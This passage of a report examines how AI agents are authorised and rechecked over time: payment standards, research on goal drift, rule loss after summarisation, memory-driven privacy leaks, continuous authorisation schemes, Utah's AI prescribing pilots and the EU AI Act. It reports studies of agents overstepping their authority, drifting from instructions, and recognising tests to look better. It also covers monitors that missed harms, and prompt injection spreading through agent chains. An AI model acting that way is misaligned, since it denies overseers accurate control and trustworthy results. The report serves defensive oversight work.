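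Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes two working groups. One is developing ways for users to let agents log in without giving them passwords, and the other is writing specifications for agent payments, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from the rival networks Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, according to the FIDO Alliance. In September, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, was still calling for open standards in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026).

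Work on card payments is at a similar stage. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for payments by agents. PYMNTS reported in October that the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer had authorised. Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International to make their protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). Until these efforts produce a common standard, the workshop's owner will have to ask each supplier which kind of proof, if any, its checkout can read.

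## Research proposals: authority that changes with the evidence

A payment mandate fixes an agent's authority on the day the owner signs it. Merchants and card companies compare each later order with the mandate, but nobody reconsiders 80 days later whether the agent should still have a $500 limit. Some researchers want software to reconsider such limits continually, reducing or restoring an agent's authority as the evidence about the agent changes.

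The O'Reilly article about the drifting research agent, published in April 2026, adds a third question to authentication and authorization: "Does it still behave like the system that earned that access?" To answer it, a company would record the agent's behavioural identity at the time of approval. This is a profile of how the agent makes decisions, including which tools it chooses, in what order, and how well its stated confidence fits the difficulty of the question. For the workshop's agent, the profile might include how many suppliers it compares before ordering and how often it asks the owner.

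Software would then compare recent behaviour with the profile. A small shift might lead to closer monitoring, a larger one to the loss of sensitive access, and a severe one to suspension until someone reviews the agent. Whether this is worth building depends partly on how much agents' behaviour changes.

### Drift in long runs

The best-known experiment, reported in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025), used a simulated investment fund. It gave agents a goal and then pressured them to pursue a different one, in transcripts more than 100,000 tokens long. All the agents drifted from the original goal to some degree, apparently in part because they increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the transcript.

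Newer models drifted much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit over 30 steps while news and stakeholder messages pressed them to cut emissions. The drift score ranged from 0 (all money invested as instructed) to 1 (all invested against instructions). Over ten runs per model, only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, drifted. The others stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations.

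Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the original goal.

This matters when a vendor switches models halfway through a job. The new model may pass the workshop's mock orders with no notes loaded, then pick up its predecessor's habits from two months of notes. The owner should repeat the mock orders with a copy of those notes loaded.

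Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini fell short of its goal when it wasn't told that the budget included shares it already held, and consistently met the goal once it was told.

Drift does not always keep growing. In rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it levelled off and that reminders of the goal reduced it. Because these results come from conversations, they are weak evidence about an agent that works for 90 days. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives a much larger figure, a 42% fall in task success, but this is even weaker evidence because it was projected from a simulation, not measured in deployed agents.

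### Lost rules and growing memories

Like Claude Code, other agents can lose an instruction when their software condenses a long history into a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this leads to violations. Each test gave an agent a rule, then a long series of harmless tasks, then a request that would break the rule. Across seven models, no agent broke a rule that was still in view, but agents broke the rule in 30% of runs after the software had condensed the history once. For a rule against purchases above $100, the violation rate rose by 43 percentage points.

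The rule's omission from the summary explains most of this. Agents broke the rule 38% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the summary kept it. Chen also tested one model on the same summary with and without the rule. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs without it and in none with it.

Violations rose most for rules particular to one organisation, by 50 points, compared with 6 for general safety norms that models tend to follow anyway. The workshop's instruction to ask about anything unusual is particular to one organisation. Chen deliberately used short summaries. Agents broke the rule in 28% of runs when summaries were limited to 15 words, compared with 7% when the limit was 300 words.

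Chen fixed this by having the software put the rule back after every summary, which added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. A program can check that a rule is still in the agent's instructions without judging the agent's behaviour.

Stored memories are harder to deal with because the agent needs them for its work. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save notes from one task and retrieve them in another. Such an agent at a medical practice might put one diabetic patient's details in a reply to another. The researchers gave the same requests to copies of an agent with memories of different lengths, including one with no memory. Violations caused by memory tended to rise as harmless notes accumulated, and the content of the notes mattered more than their order.

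They also built a monitor that examines what the agent has retrieved before the agent writes a reply. The monitor caught 97% of violations in one set of new requests and 98% in another. These figures don't show how many harmless replies it would delay.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a smaller effect. An agent built on Qwen3-32B learned from its own experience over more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks. In a separate safety test, the share of attacks that succeeded against it rose from about 52% to just over 55% and stayed there. This is a small increase in one model, and the high initial success rate of attacks is a bigger problem than the drift.

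Other behaviour that researchers call drift is present from the start. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for useful details. Across 25,207 runs, the most capable models overstepped their authority 43% to 61% of the time, mostly by collecting too much data early in the task. They did so without being attacked. For 86% of the analysed tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping.

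The tasks were designed to tempt agents to overstep, so these rates don't estimate how often they do so in ordinary work. Each model's rate was stable across repeated runs, so a careful test before deployment could have revealed this tendency.

Together, the experiments give little evidence that agents generally degrade over time. They better support rechecking agents after particular events, such as a condensed history, a large addition to memory or a handover from another model.

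### Usage control

The idea of reconsidering a permission during use is more than 20 years old. In 2004 Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu set out a model called usage control. As Shajari describes it, the system keeps making decisions during use, and the facts behind those decisions can change in that time.

A network allows a prepaid phone call because the caller has credit. The call uses up that credit, and the network ends the call when none is left. The permission ends because using it changed the fact it depended on, even though the caller did nothing wrong and nobody revoked anything. A running total on the workshop's card works the same way, since each order reduces what the agent may still spend.

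Credit is easy to measure, but the owner's confidence in an agent rests on tests and past performance, which are harder to quantify. Shajari tries to connect this evidence to the agent's authority in a proposal called Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA).

### How ACCA sets an agent's authority

The principal first sets a ceiling, the most the agent may ever do. ACCA then works out how much of that authority the current evidence justifies:

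1. It collects evidence, such as test results, and sets aside anything that is no longer valid or does not apply to current conditions.
2. It works out which claims the remaining evidence supports, for example that the agent can trade safely without supervision.
3. It applies the principal's policy, which translates those claims into limits on what the agent may do.

The first step is the most distinctive. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

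Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose the workshop's agent passed 200 mock orders on day 1. On day 40 the vendor installs a new model. The test record is still genuine, so it remains valid, but it describes a different model and no longer applies. The policy might then lower the limit from $500 to $100 until the new model has passed the same test.

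The agent's authority can also shrink even if the agent hasn't changed. If a storm closes half the sawmills and the price of oak doubles, mock orders at last month's prices are poor evidence of how the agent will buy. A bank or a zero-trust network could respond to such an event too, but someone would have to write a rule for it.

ACCA gives each state of the agent's authority a version number, which goes up whenever that authority expands or shrinks. Every approved action carries the version number that was current when the system approved it. In Shajari's illustration, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the enforcement point compares the two numbers and refuses the order because they differ. The agent can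 request approval again, but the system will check the order against the new limit.

This addresses the gap between time of check and time of use. Shajari cites a similar case from the security organisation OWASP, in which an agent gets approval for a purchase, the user then lowers the spending limit, and the purchase goes ahead on the old approval.

A single version number doesn't track every relevant change. Suppose an agent may place orders up to $10,000, and an $8,000 order also needs clearance from a compliance officer. If the officer withdraws that clearance, the agent's general authority is unchanged, so the number stays the same. Shajari proposes a second number for such cases but has not built it.

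### Results from the trading tests

Shajari tested ACCA only in trading, using controlled scenarios and a simulated broker. In the main scenario, the principal's ceiling stayed at $30,000 per order, and only the market changed.

| Market conditions | Version | Largest order | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the evidence | 1 | $10,000 | Place live orders by itself |
| Unfamiliar | 2 | $1,000 | Propose simulated orders for a person to approve |
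| Back to those covered | 3 | Earlier limit restored | Place live orders by itself |

In another scenario, the system approved an order under version 1 but refused it after version 2 reduced the agent's authority, so the order never reached the broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not change the version number, so the system did not recheck every pending order.

The agent's authority depends as much on the policy as on the evidence. Given the same loss of evidence, a cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while a bolder one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. ACCA can apply either policy consistently, but somebody still has to decide how much authority the agent should lose when a test fails or becomes outdated.

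These tests show that the program follows its rules. Shajari wrote both the program and the scenarios, has patent applications pending on related ideas, and is open about the limits of the evaluation. The tests fed each change directly to the system, so they don't measure how quickly it would detect a change on its own. Until it detects the change, an old approval still has the current version number and goes through. The refusal also took place at a gateway in front of the broker, so a real broker that doesn't check version numbers could still accept an order if the agent's authority shrank just after the gateway's check.

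Shajari also did not compare ACCA with a simpler setup, such as five-minute tokens and a short list of events that trigger a new check. For the workshop, a rule that lowers the limit after every model update would probably achieve much the same result. ACCA might be more useful to a company with hundreds of agents and thousands of test results, if it saved staff from writing each rule by hand. But staff must also specify which evidence depends on which conditions, and nobody has measured whether that takes less work than writing the rules.

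### Compromise in a chain of agents

ACCA's tests concerned a single agent's authority. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) considers chains in which one agent delegates to another. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a pricing agent to compare timber merchants, and the pricing agent asks a search agent to read their catalogues. If a prompt injection takes over the purchasing agent, the other two still have valid credentials. A system that checks only the agent making the request would let them carry on.

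Agent-ZTA would record who delegated what to whom and store reports on each agent's condition. A separate monitor has to detect the compromise. When the monitor reports it, the system identifies the part of the delegation chain that depends on the affected agent and applies the owner's policy at the next request. The policy might let the search agent keep reading catalogues but stop the pricing agent from writing to merchants. In the strictest setting, which Khan and Syed call jail mode, an agent might read only approved diagnostic material.

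Evidence about one agent also affects the agents above it in the chain. If the search agent reads a catalogue page with hidden instructions, the system reassesses any timber order that relies on the search agent's findings. The purchasing agent can still buy packaging, because that work doesn't depend on the search agent. This is less disruptive than revoking the purchasing agent's credential, which would stop all its work.

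No report can give an agent more authority than it received through the chain. If D is the authority it received and E is what it may use at the moment, then E ⊆ D. If a required report is missing or too old, the system refuses the action. This is safer than assuming that all is well, but a broken monitor could stop the workshop's purchasing.

Khan and Syed worked through six example decisions, such as allowing a read and refusing a write after an agent higher up the chain had deteriorated, but they ran no experiments. The examples show that the rules produce the intended answers, but not how much harm the system would prevent or how much it would slow agents down. The result would depend heavily on the policy, because one false alarm will stop a lot of legitimate work if the policy treats too many agents as connected, and a compromise will spread if it treats too few that way.

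### Normal behaviour and new tasks

Both proposals can use reports of unusual behaviour, but recognising it requires knowing what is usual for an agent. Language models' output varies even when nothing has changed. In single-question tests, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that the share of distinct answers reached 100% at a moderately random setting. With randomness set to zero, the lowest share was still 9%.

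Software can deal with some of this variation by comparing how often things happen instead of comparing individual answers, but a small business produces little data. Suppose the workshop's agent places three orders a day and normally chooses the more expensive of two suppliers 10% of the time, but a change in its notes raises this to 20%. An alarm that goes off at five such orders in a week would go off falsely in about 5% of normal weeks and catch the change in about 41% of the weeks after it. Over four weeks, in which the agent would place 84 orders, an alarm set at 14 such orders would catch the change about 81% of the time, with a false alarm in about 4% of normal four-week periods. A vendor that pooled data from a thousand similar customers could notice the same change within a day.

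A legitimate new task can also look like drift. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through the mailbox of one employee at Enron, the American energy company, from January 2000 to August 2001, as the company headed for collapse and its email became more sensitive. Violations increased for the agent with memory, but also for a version that could not have drifted because it remembered nothing between messages. A monitor that compared that version's later replies with its replies from January 2000 might still have misclassified a change in the mail as a change in the agent.

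The researchers dealt with this by keeping the requests fixed. The workshop could give a copy of its agent, with its current notes, the same 20 mock orders every week. A lasting change in the results would then point to a change in the agent rather than in the timber market. The owner could also tell the monitoring program about new work in advance, such as the agent's search for a new oak supplier this month.

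A mild response to unusual behaviour also helps. O'Reilly's article describes some drift as legitimate adaptation, so a first alert might only require the owner's approval for large orders. If any alert could suspend the agent, an attacker could stop the workshop's purchasing by sending it strange messages. Shajari calls this an authority-denial attack and suggests asking for corroboration when the evidence is ambiguous but responding at once to proof of tampering.

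### Recognised tests and shared blind spots

Weekly mock orders are useful only if the agent treats them like real ones. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it, with or without anything like an intention to deceive. Its results could then be genuine, recent and from the right market conditions, and still make the agent look better than it is. ACCA would accept them because they are valid and applicable. Shajari acknowledges that the model cannot represent this problem and leaves it to future work.

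Repeating the test would not help, since the agent could recognise it each time. More realistic tests would help somewhat, though nobody can be sure that the agent hasn't recognised them. Records of real work avoid this problem because they involve no test, but they show harm only after it has happened. The owner can limit that harm by starting the agent on small, returnable orders and by keeping the spending ceiling low enough that a misleading test result cannot lead to a ruinous purchase.

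Monitors have a related weakness. A monitor built on the same model as the agent, or on one with similar training, may accept the same bad argument. Even a different model can make the same mistake if it relies on the agent's own account of events, as happened when monitors accepted Claude Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both, but if the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, 5% do.

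Using a different company's model may reduce the overlap, but a different source of information is probably more useful. The workshop's order book, for example, doesn't depend on how any model reads a catalogue page.

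## Staged approval by regulators: Utah's prescribing pilot and the EU AI Act

ACCA has adjusted an agent's authority only in simulated trading, but Utah is trying a simpler version of the idea on patients. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI prescribes acne treatments and physicians check less of its work as its record grows (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce, 2026).

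In Utah's pilot, adults with mild to moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the app turns the images into a severity score and refers severe cases to a human doctor. For other patients, the AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. This limit applies at every stage of the pilot, no matter how well the AI performs.

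### Three stages of review

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of the stages, which differs in places from the account in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| Stage | ABC News, quoting the company | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | One physician approves each prescription |
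| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | The same, with daily reviews |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human | A physician reviews a sample each week |

The second stage may also end later than the 500th patient. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it covers roughly 500 patients after the first 100, so it would end at about the 600th.

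The company says the first stage will last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, it needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies can propose benchmarks but the state must approve them, and a pilot that misses one does not advance.

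Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes state rules for 12 months, and only for the services in the company's proposal. It makes the proposal's safeguards and oversight methods binding and bars the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. But Utah can't waive federal law. In ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asked whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed federal review before the launch.

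### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians find no errors in the first n cases. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean cases the bound is 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%. This is good evidence against common errors but weak evidence against rare ones.

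| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 cases | Chance of no errors in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

A fault that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would probably not show up before full review ended. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 cases without serious harm.

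The pilot allows some ordinary disagreements between physicians and the AI. If physicians agree with the AI in exactly 95 of the first 100 cases, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 10%. Luck also matters a good deal with so few cases. An AI that agreed with physicians 90% of the time in the long run would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real cases. If its long-run agreement rate were exactly 96%, it would have about a 21% chance of falling short of 95.

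A physician's agreement with the AI also doesn't prove that a prescription is right. Physicians disagree about acne creams, often harmlessly, and a physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it. The company says two physicians judge each case separately, which should help, especially if they decide before seeing what the AI chose.

### What a sample finds

In the third stage, most prescriptions go out without any physician looking at them. Suppose, for example, that the AI writes 200 prescriptions a month and each has a 1% chance of containing an error. A 10% random sample would contain 20 prescriptions, and the chance that at least one of them has an error is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. At any volume, a 10% sample will include, on average, a tenth of the errors.

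The first two stages take at least 12 weeks, so the third could last about nine months. Over that time, the monthly samples would total 180 cases and have about an 84% chance of including an error of this kind. That pace is tolerable for a cream that irritates the skin but would be far too slow for a drug that could cause a heart attack.

Reviewing every side effect and referral improves on random sampling because it directs physicians to cases where something has visibly gone wrong. Patients also answer weekly questions about their progress. Neither check helps much with errors the patient doesn't notice, such as when the app mistakes a small skin cancer for a pimple, so the random sample is still needed for those.

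### When the count should start again

The 3/n bound assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones. If a skin condition affects 5% of patients and the AI treats it wrongly 20% of the time, the first 100 patients would include about five people with the condition, and the AI would have a 33% chance of treating all five correctly. Five correct treatments would rule out only error rates above about 45%, so the record for the whole group would overstate the AI's safety for these patients.

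Utah has already changed the rule for advancing another pilot, in which the company Doctronic has been using an AI since January to renew existing prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions that include high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. At first, the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 within each group of medications before that group advances. Under the old rule, 240 blood-pressure renewals and ten for antidepressants could have moved both groups forward, even though ten error-free renewals rule out only error rates above about 26%.

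The same reasoning applies if Nolla widens its service. Fadul told KSL that he hopes to include patients from the age of 13, and he sees promise in treating influenza and urinary tract infections. Nolla's present proposal doesn't allow this, so the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the other parties would have to sign a written amendment. The state could then demand a new count, though the amendment clause doesn't require one. A sensible amendment would start teenagers in the first stage and leave adults at their current stage.

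A new model version is easier to overlook because the app looks the same to patients and physicians. The contract requires Nolla to follow the methods and safety protocols in its proposal, so an update that changed those would need an amendment. A new model that chose different treatments might not need one if the methods and protocols stayed the same. Repeated attestation would at least reveal that the model had changed.

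Physicians would not have to start over with the new model. Nolla could run it on the saved photographs and answers of the 500 patients whose cases physicians had already reviewed. If it chose a different treatment for 4% of them, physicians would have 20 cases to read. This comparison would be unreliable if Nolla had trained the new model on the same 500 cases, so physicians would still need to review some new ones.

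### The EU AI Act's version

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, handles changes more explicitly but has no stages like Utah's. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, which cover areas such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers do this themselves. An outside body assesses AI in many medical devices, and a European version of Nolla's app would probably need outside assessment too.

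Once the system is on sale, the provider must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Businesses that use the system have to monitor it too. Unlike the physicians' reviews in Utah, these duties don't taper off after a run of good results. But the Act sets no minimum number of cases to review, so a provider could comply with much less checking than Nolla's first 500 patients receive.

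A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, if the maker of an acne app assessed it for adults only and later offered it to 13-year-olds, that would alter its intended purpose. Monthly retraining would not count as a substantial modification if the maker had documented the plan for it and the first assessment had covered that plan. This exemption spares providers a new assessment for every small update, but it also gives them a reason to describe their future changes broadly.

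Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Older guides may give the original date, so providers should check the current text of the Act for their deadline.

How far the EU AI Act applies to a general-purpose agent depends mostly on what the agent is used for. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must also evaluate them and track serious incidents. These duties apply however customers use the model. The furniture workshop's purchasing agent would not be high-risk, because buying timber is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the owner told the same agent to rank job applicants, that use probably would be high-risk.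 The workshop could then take on a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, because it had changed the agent's purpose. The owner could make this change with a one-sentence instruction and not know that it had legal consequences.

### Whether a good record should mean fewer checks

The argument for Utah's graduated trust is that review is most valuable when people know least about a system. Review also takes a lot of physicians' time. If two physicians each spent five minutes on each of 2,000 prescriptions a month, they would need about 333 hours in total, while one physician reading a 10% sample would need about 17. Physicians could spend the time saved on patients with more serious problems, which is Nolla's own argument for the service. Real cases are better evidence than a test before launch, and in the first stage physicians can gather them while blocking any mistake they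 spot.

Staged approval can also hold a company back. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months, when physicians still had to approve every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. An earlier state update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions no serious incidents after about three months, but no robust evidence of benefit either.

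That update also reported that an outside team tested the system by attacking it and found potential vulnerabilities, although the state thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. A good record with hundreds of honest patients provides almost no evidence about how an AI responds to someone trying to trick it. This may be the biggest weakness of a clean record for an agent with a mailbox and a payment card, because a prompt injection can succeed after any number of ordinary emails.

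Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in April. In May Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, wrote to the state that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That accurately describes the third stage, but whether it is a decisive objection depends on the drug. The objection is much stronger for some of Doctronic's 192 drugs than for an acne cream. Utah's own rule likewise requires more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

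Commercial pressure is harder to deal with. In its reply to the board, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) denied that the state had any financial interest in a company's success, but the companies themselves have one. Two physicians' time on one case probably costs more than the $4.99 a patient pays per month, so Nolla has a strong reason to leave the first stage as soon as it can. Fadul advises Nolla and is also on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot, so the agreement rate that determines whether Nolla advances may come partly from people who work for it.

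Utah has some protection against this. It requires monthly reports, audits the main figures and can end a pilot at any time, and it has begun an independent review of Doctronic's results. The safeguards would be stronger if the state chose the reviewing physicians, or at least had outsiders re-read a random share of their decisions. It would also help to agree in advance on what would return a pilot to the previous stage, because otherwise the company will be arguing for leniency just after something has gone wrong, when it has the most to lose.

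The workshop places too few orders to copy Utah's numbers. At three a day, the owner would spend 33 days approving the first 100 and would not reach the 500th within the agent's 90 days. Even 270 orders without a mistake would leave an upper bound of about 1.1% on the error rate. The agent's vendor could get a much lower bound by pooling records from many customers, but it would then be reporting the results and would have the same reason as Nolla to want good ones.

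## How the cases compare, and how to divide checks between the start and the run

Without a long record to rely on, the workshop's owner has to decide on day 1 which checks to make once and which to repeat. The eight cases differ in what people checked, when they checked it and what resources that took.

| Case | At the start, and what it can catch | During use, and what it can catch | How fast the later check works | Main cost |
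|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Identity and purpose of the account: false identities | Payments against rules: takeovers and mules | Before a payment or some time after it | Staff time on alerts, most of them false |
| Zero-trust networks | Enrolment of people, machines and programs: unknown requesters | Each request or session: withdrawn rights, unsafe machines | Seconds to 15 minutes once someone reports a problem | Wrong refusals, and a standstill if the decision point fails |
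| Failures after approval | The product, tool or test environment: a bad product, an open connection | Very little in practice, though logs and file comparisons could have caught most of it | About a week to more than six months, as things turned out | Interrupted service, computing power for monitors |
| Coding agents | Deny rules, plans and the wording of the request: forbidden commands, misunderstandings | A user or classifier reviews actions: steps beyond the request | Before the action | Wrong blocks, the user's attention |
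| Agent credentials | Who the agent is and who authorised it: agents without authority | Signature and expiry: withdrawn grants, some copied keys | At once or within minutes | Managing keys, and a record of where the agent goes |
| Agent payments | Registration and signed limits: unregistered agents | Each order against the limits: excessive amounts, altered carts | Before payment | Signing mandates, refused orders |
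| Research proposals | A ceiling and a profile of normal behaviour: nothing by themselves, but the ceiling caps the harm | Fresh evidence: outdated tests, some drift | At the next action after detection, which can take weeks | Keeping tests up to date |
| Staged approval | Permitted treatments and the first cases: common errors | Reviews that thin out over time: some rarer errors | Before the prescription at first, up to a month later in the end | Physicians' time |

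### What the cases have in common

In most of the cases, the first check and the later ones catch different failures, so improving one does little to make up for neglecting the other. Monzo and TD Bank each relied on one stage to cover for the other, and regulators punished both. Zero-trust networks check far more often than banks do, but each check repeats any mistake an administrator made at enrolment. An agent's credential can prove at every request who authorised the agent, but it doesn't indicate how the agent will behave. A payment mandate with a $500 limit will stop every order over that amount but still allow unnecessary orders within it.

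Repeated checks also help only if someone reviews the evidence and acts on it. The failures after approval lasted as long as they did largely because nobody was watching the logs that recorded them. The research proposals have the same weakness, since an agent keeps its full authority until something detects the change.

Two cases are exceptions. In one test of coding agents, an accurate sentence about scope at the start helped more than checking every action. In Utah, checks become lighter as the record grows. This suits a system prone to accidental errors better than one that strangers are trying to trick.

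The cost of a check depends more on whether software or a person does it than on the field. Software can compare an order with a fixed limit for a fraction of a cent, so it may as well check every order. Checks that need a person's judgement are much more expensive, so the owner needs some way to decide how often to do them.

### How often to check

Suppose each check costs c dollars. Faults appear at random at an average rate of λ a day, and each fault does d dollars of damage a day until a check finds it. If the owner checks every T days, the checks cost c/T a day. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so it lasts T/2 days on average, and faults cost λdT/2 a day. The total is

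cost per day = c/T + λdT/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c/(λd))

For the purchasing agent, a check might mean spending five minutes reviewing the latest orders, at a cost of about $2. If a fault appears once in 200 days and costs $500 a day, roughly one bad order at the limit, the best interval between checks is √(4/2.5), or about 1.3 days.

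| Interval | Checks, per day | Expected damage, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | $16.00 | $0.16 | $16.16 |
| 1 day | $2.00 | $1.25 | $3.25 |
| 1.3 days | $1.58 | $1.58 | $3.16 |
| 7 days | $0.29 | $8.75 | $9.04 |
| 30 days | $0.07 | $37.50 | $37.57 |

If a fault could cost $50,000 a day, for instance because the agent could also pay invoices by bank transfer, the best interval would be about 3 hours, counting around the clock. The damage is 100 times greater, but the interval is only ten times shorter because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the daily damage.

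Because of the square root, a wrong estimate of the fault rate also raises the total cost only modestly. Nobody knows how often a purchasing agent develops a fault, so the owner has to guess. If faults are four times as common as the owner thinks, the chosen interval is twice as long as it should be, but the total cost is only 25% above the minimum.

*Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, published in the operations research journal *Management Science*, gives a more general treatment that lets the frequency of checks change over time. It also gives a schedule for when the probability of failure is unknown. Varying the frequency makes sense for the workshop, because faults are more likely just after a model update. If the risk were ten times higher in the week after an update, the best interval for that week would fall to about 10 hours.

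So far the calculation assumes a check always finds the fault. If a check succeeds with probability s, the owner needs 1/s checks on average, and the fault lasts T(1/s − 1/2) days instead of T/2. If checks work half the time, a fault lasts three times as long, the best interval drops to about 18 hours, and the total cost rises to about $5.50 a day.

This assumes that each check has an independent chance of success. If the checks test for the wrong thing, s is zero, and running them more often won't help.

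### A comparison from US security clearances

US security clearances provide a direct comparison of periodic and continuous checks, which none of the eight cases does. The government used to reinvestigate people with Secret clearances every ten years and those with Top Secret clearances every five, according to the Department of Defense's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. It now searches criminal and other records automatically and sends an alert when it finds something. One alert, about an arrest warrant for attempted murder, arrived the day after the incident, five and a half years before the person's next reinvestigation was due.

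The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs most of this vetting. Its official magazine, *Gatekeeper* (2024), says continuous vetting finds potential problems an average of six years and seven months sooner for people with Secret clearances, and two years and five months sooner for those with Top Secret clearances. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the last quarter of 2025 gives similar DCSA estimates of seven years for moderate-risk positions and three for high-risk ones.

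If problems begin at random times, the average delay under periodic checks should be half the interval, or five years for Secret and two and a half for Top Secret. DCSA's estimate for Top Secret matches this almost exactly. Its estimate for Secret is too large, perhaps because many of these people had recently been investigated and their next investigation was far off. Both are DCSA's estimates of its own programme's results, and they depend on when the old system would have found the same problems, which nobody can observe.

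Faster detection produced a lot of work. Continuous vetting generates about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter. Between 2021 and 2024 it identified more than 250,000 actionable problems that nobody had reported, and these led to 850 revoked clearances, or about one for every 294 alerts. Jones notes in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* that an actionable alert means only that there is new information to review. Alerts that don't lead to a revocation can still be accurate and useful. An early warning about someone's debts, for example, may lead to help before the problem becomes serious.

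Reviewers have struggled to keep up. Czyz (2026) told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that alerts needing review rose from roughly 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Jones estimates from official charts that the number later fell to about 50,000, but the backlog of alerts that needed further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

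*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that unresolved alerts have kept some contractors' employees from moving to new positions. At the Department of Homeland Security, the average review took 13 days, and 92% of alerts were low-risk.

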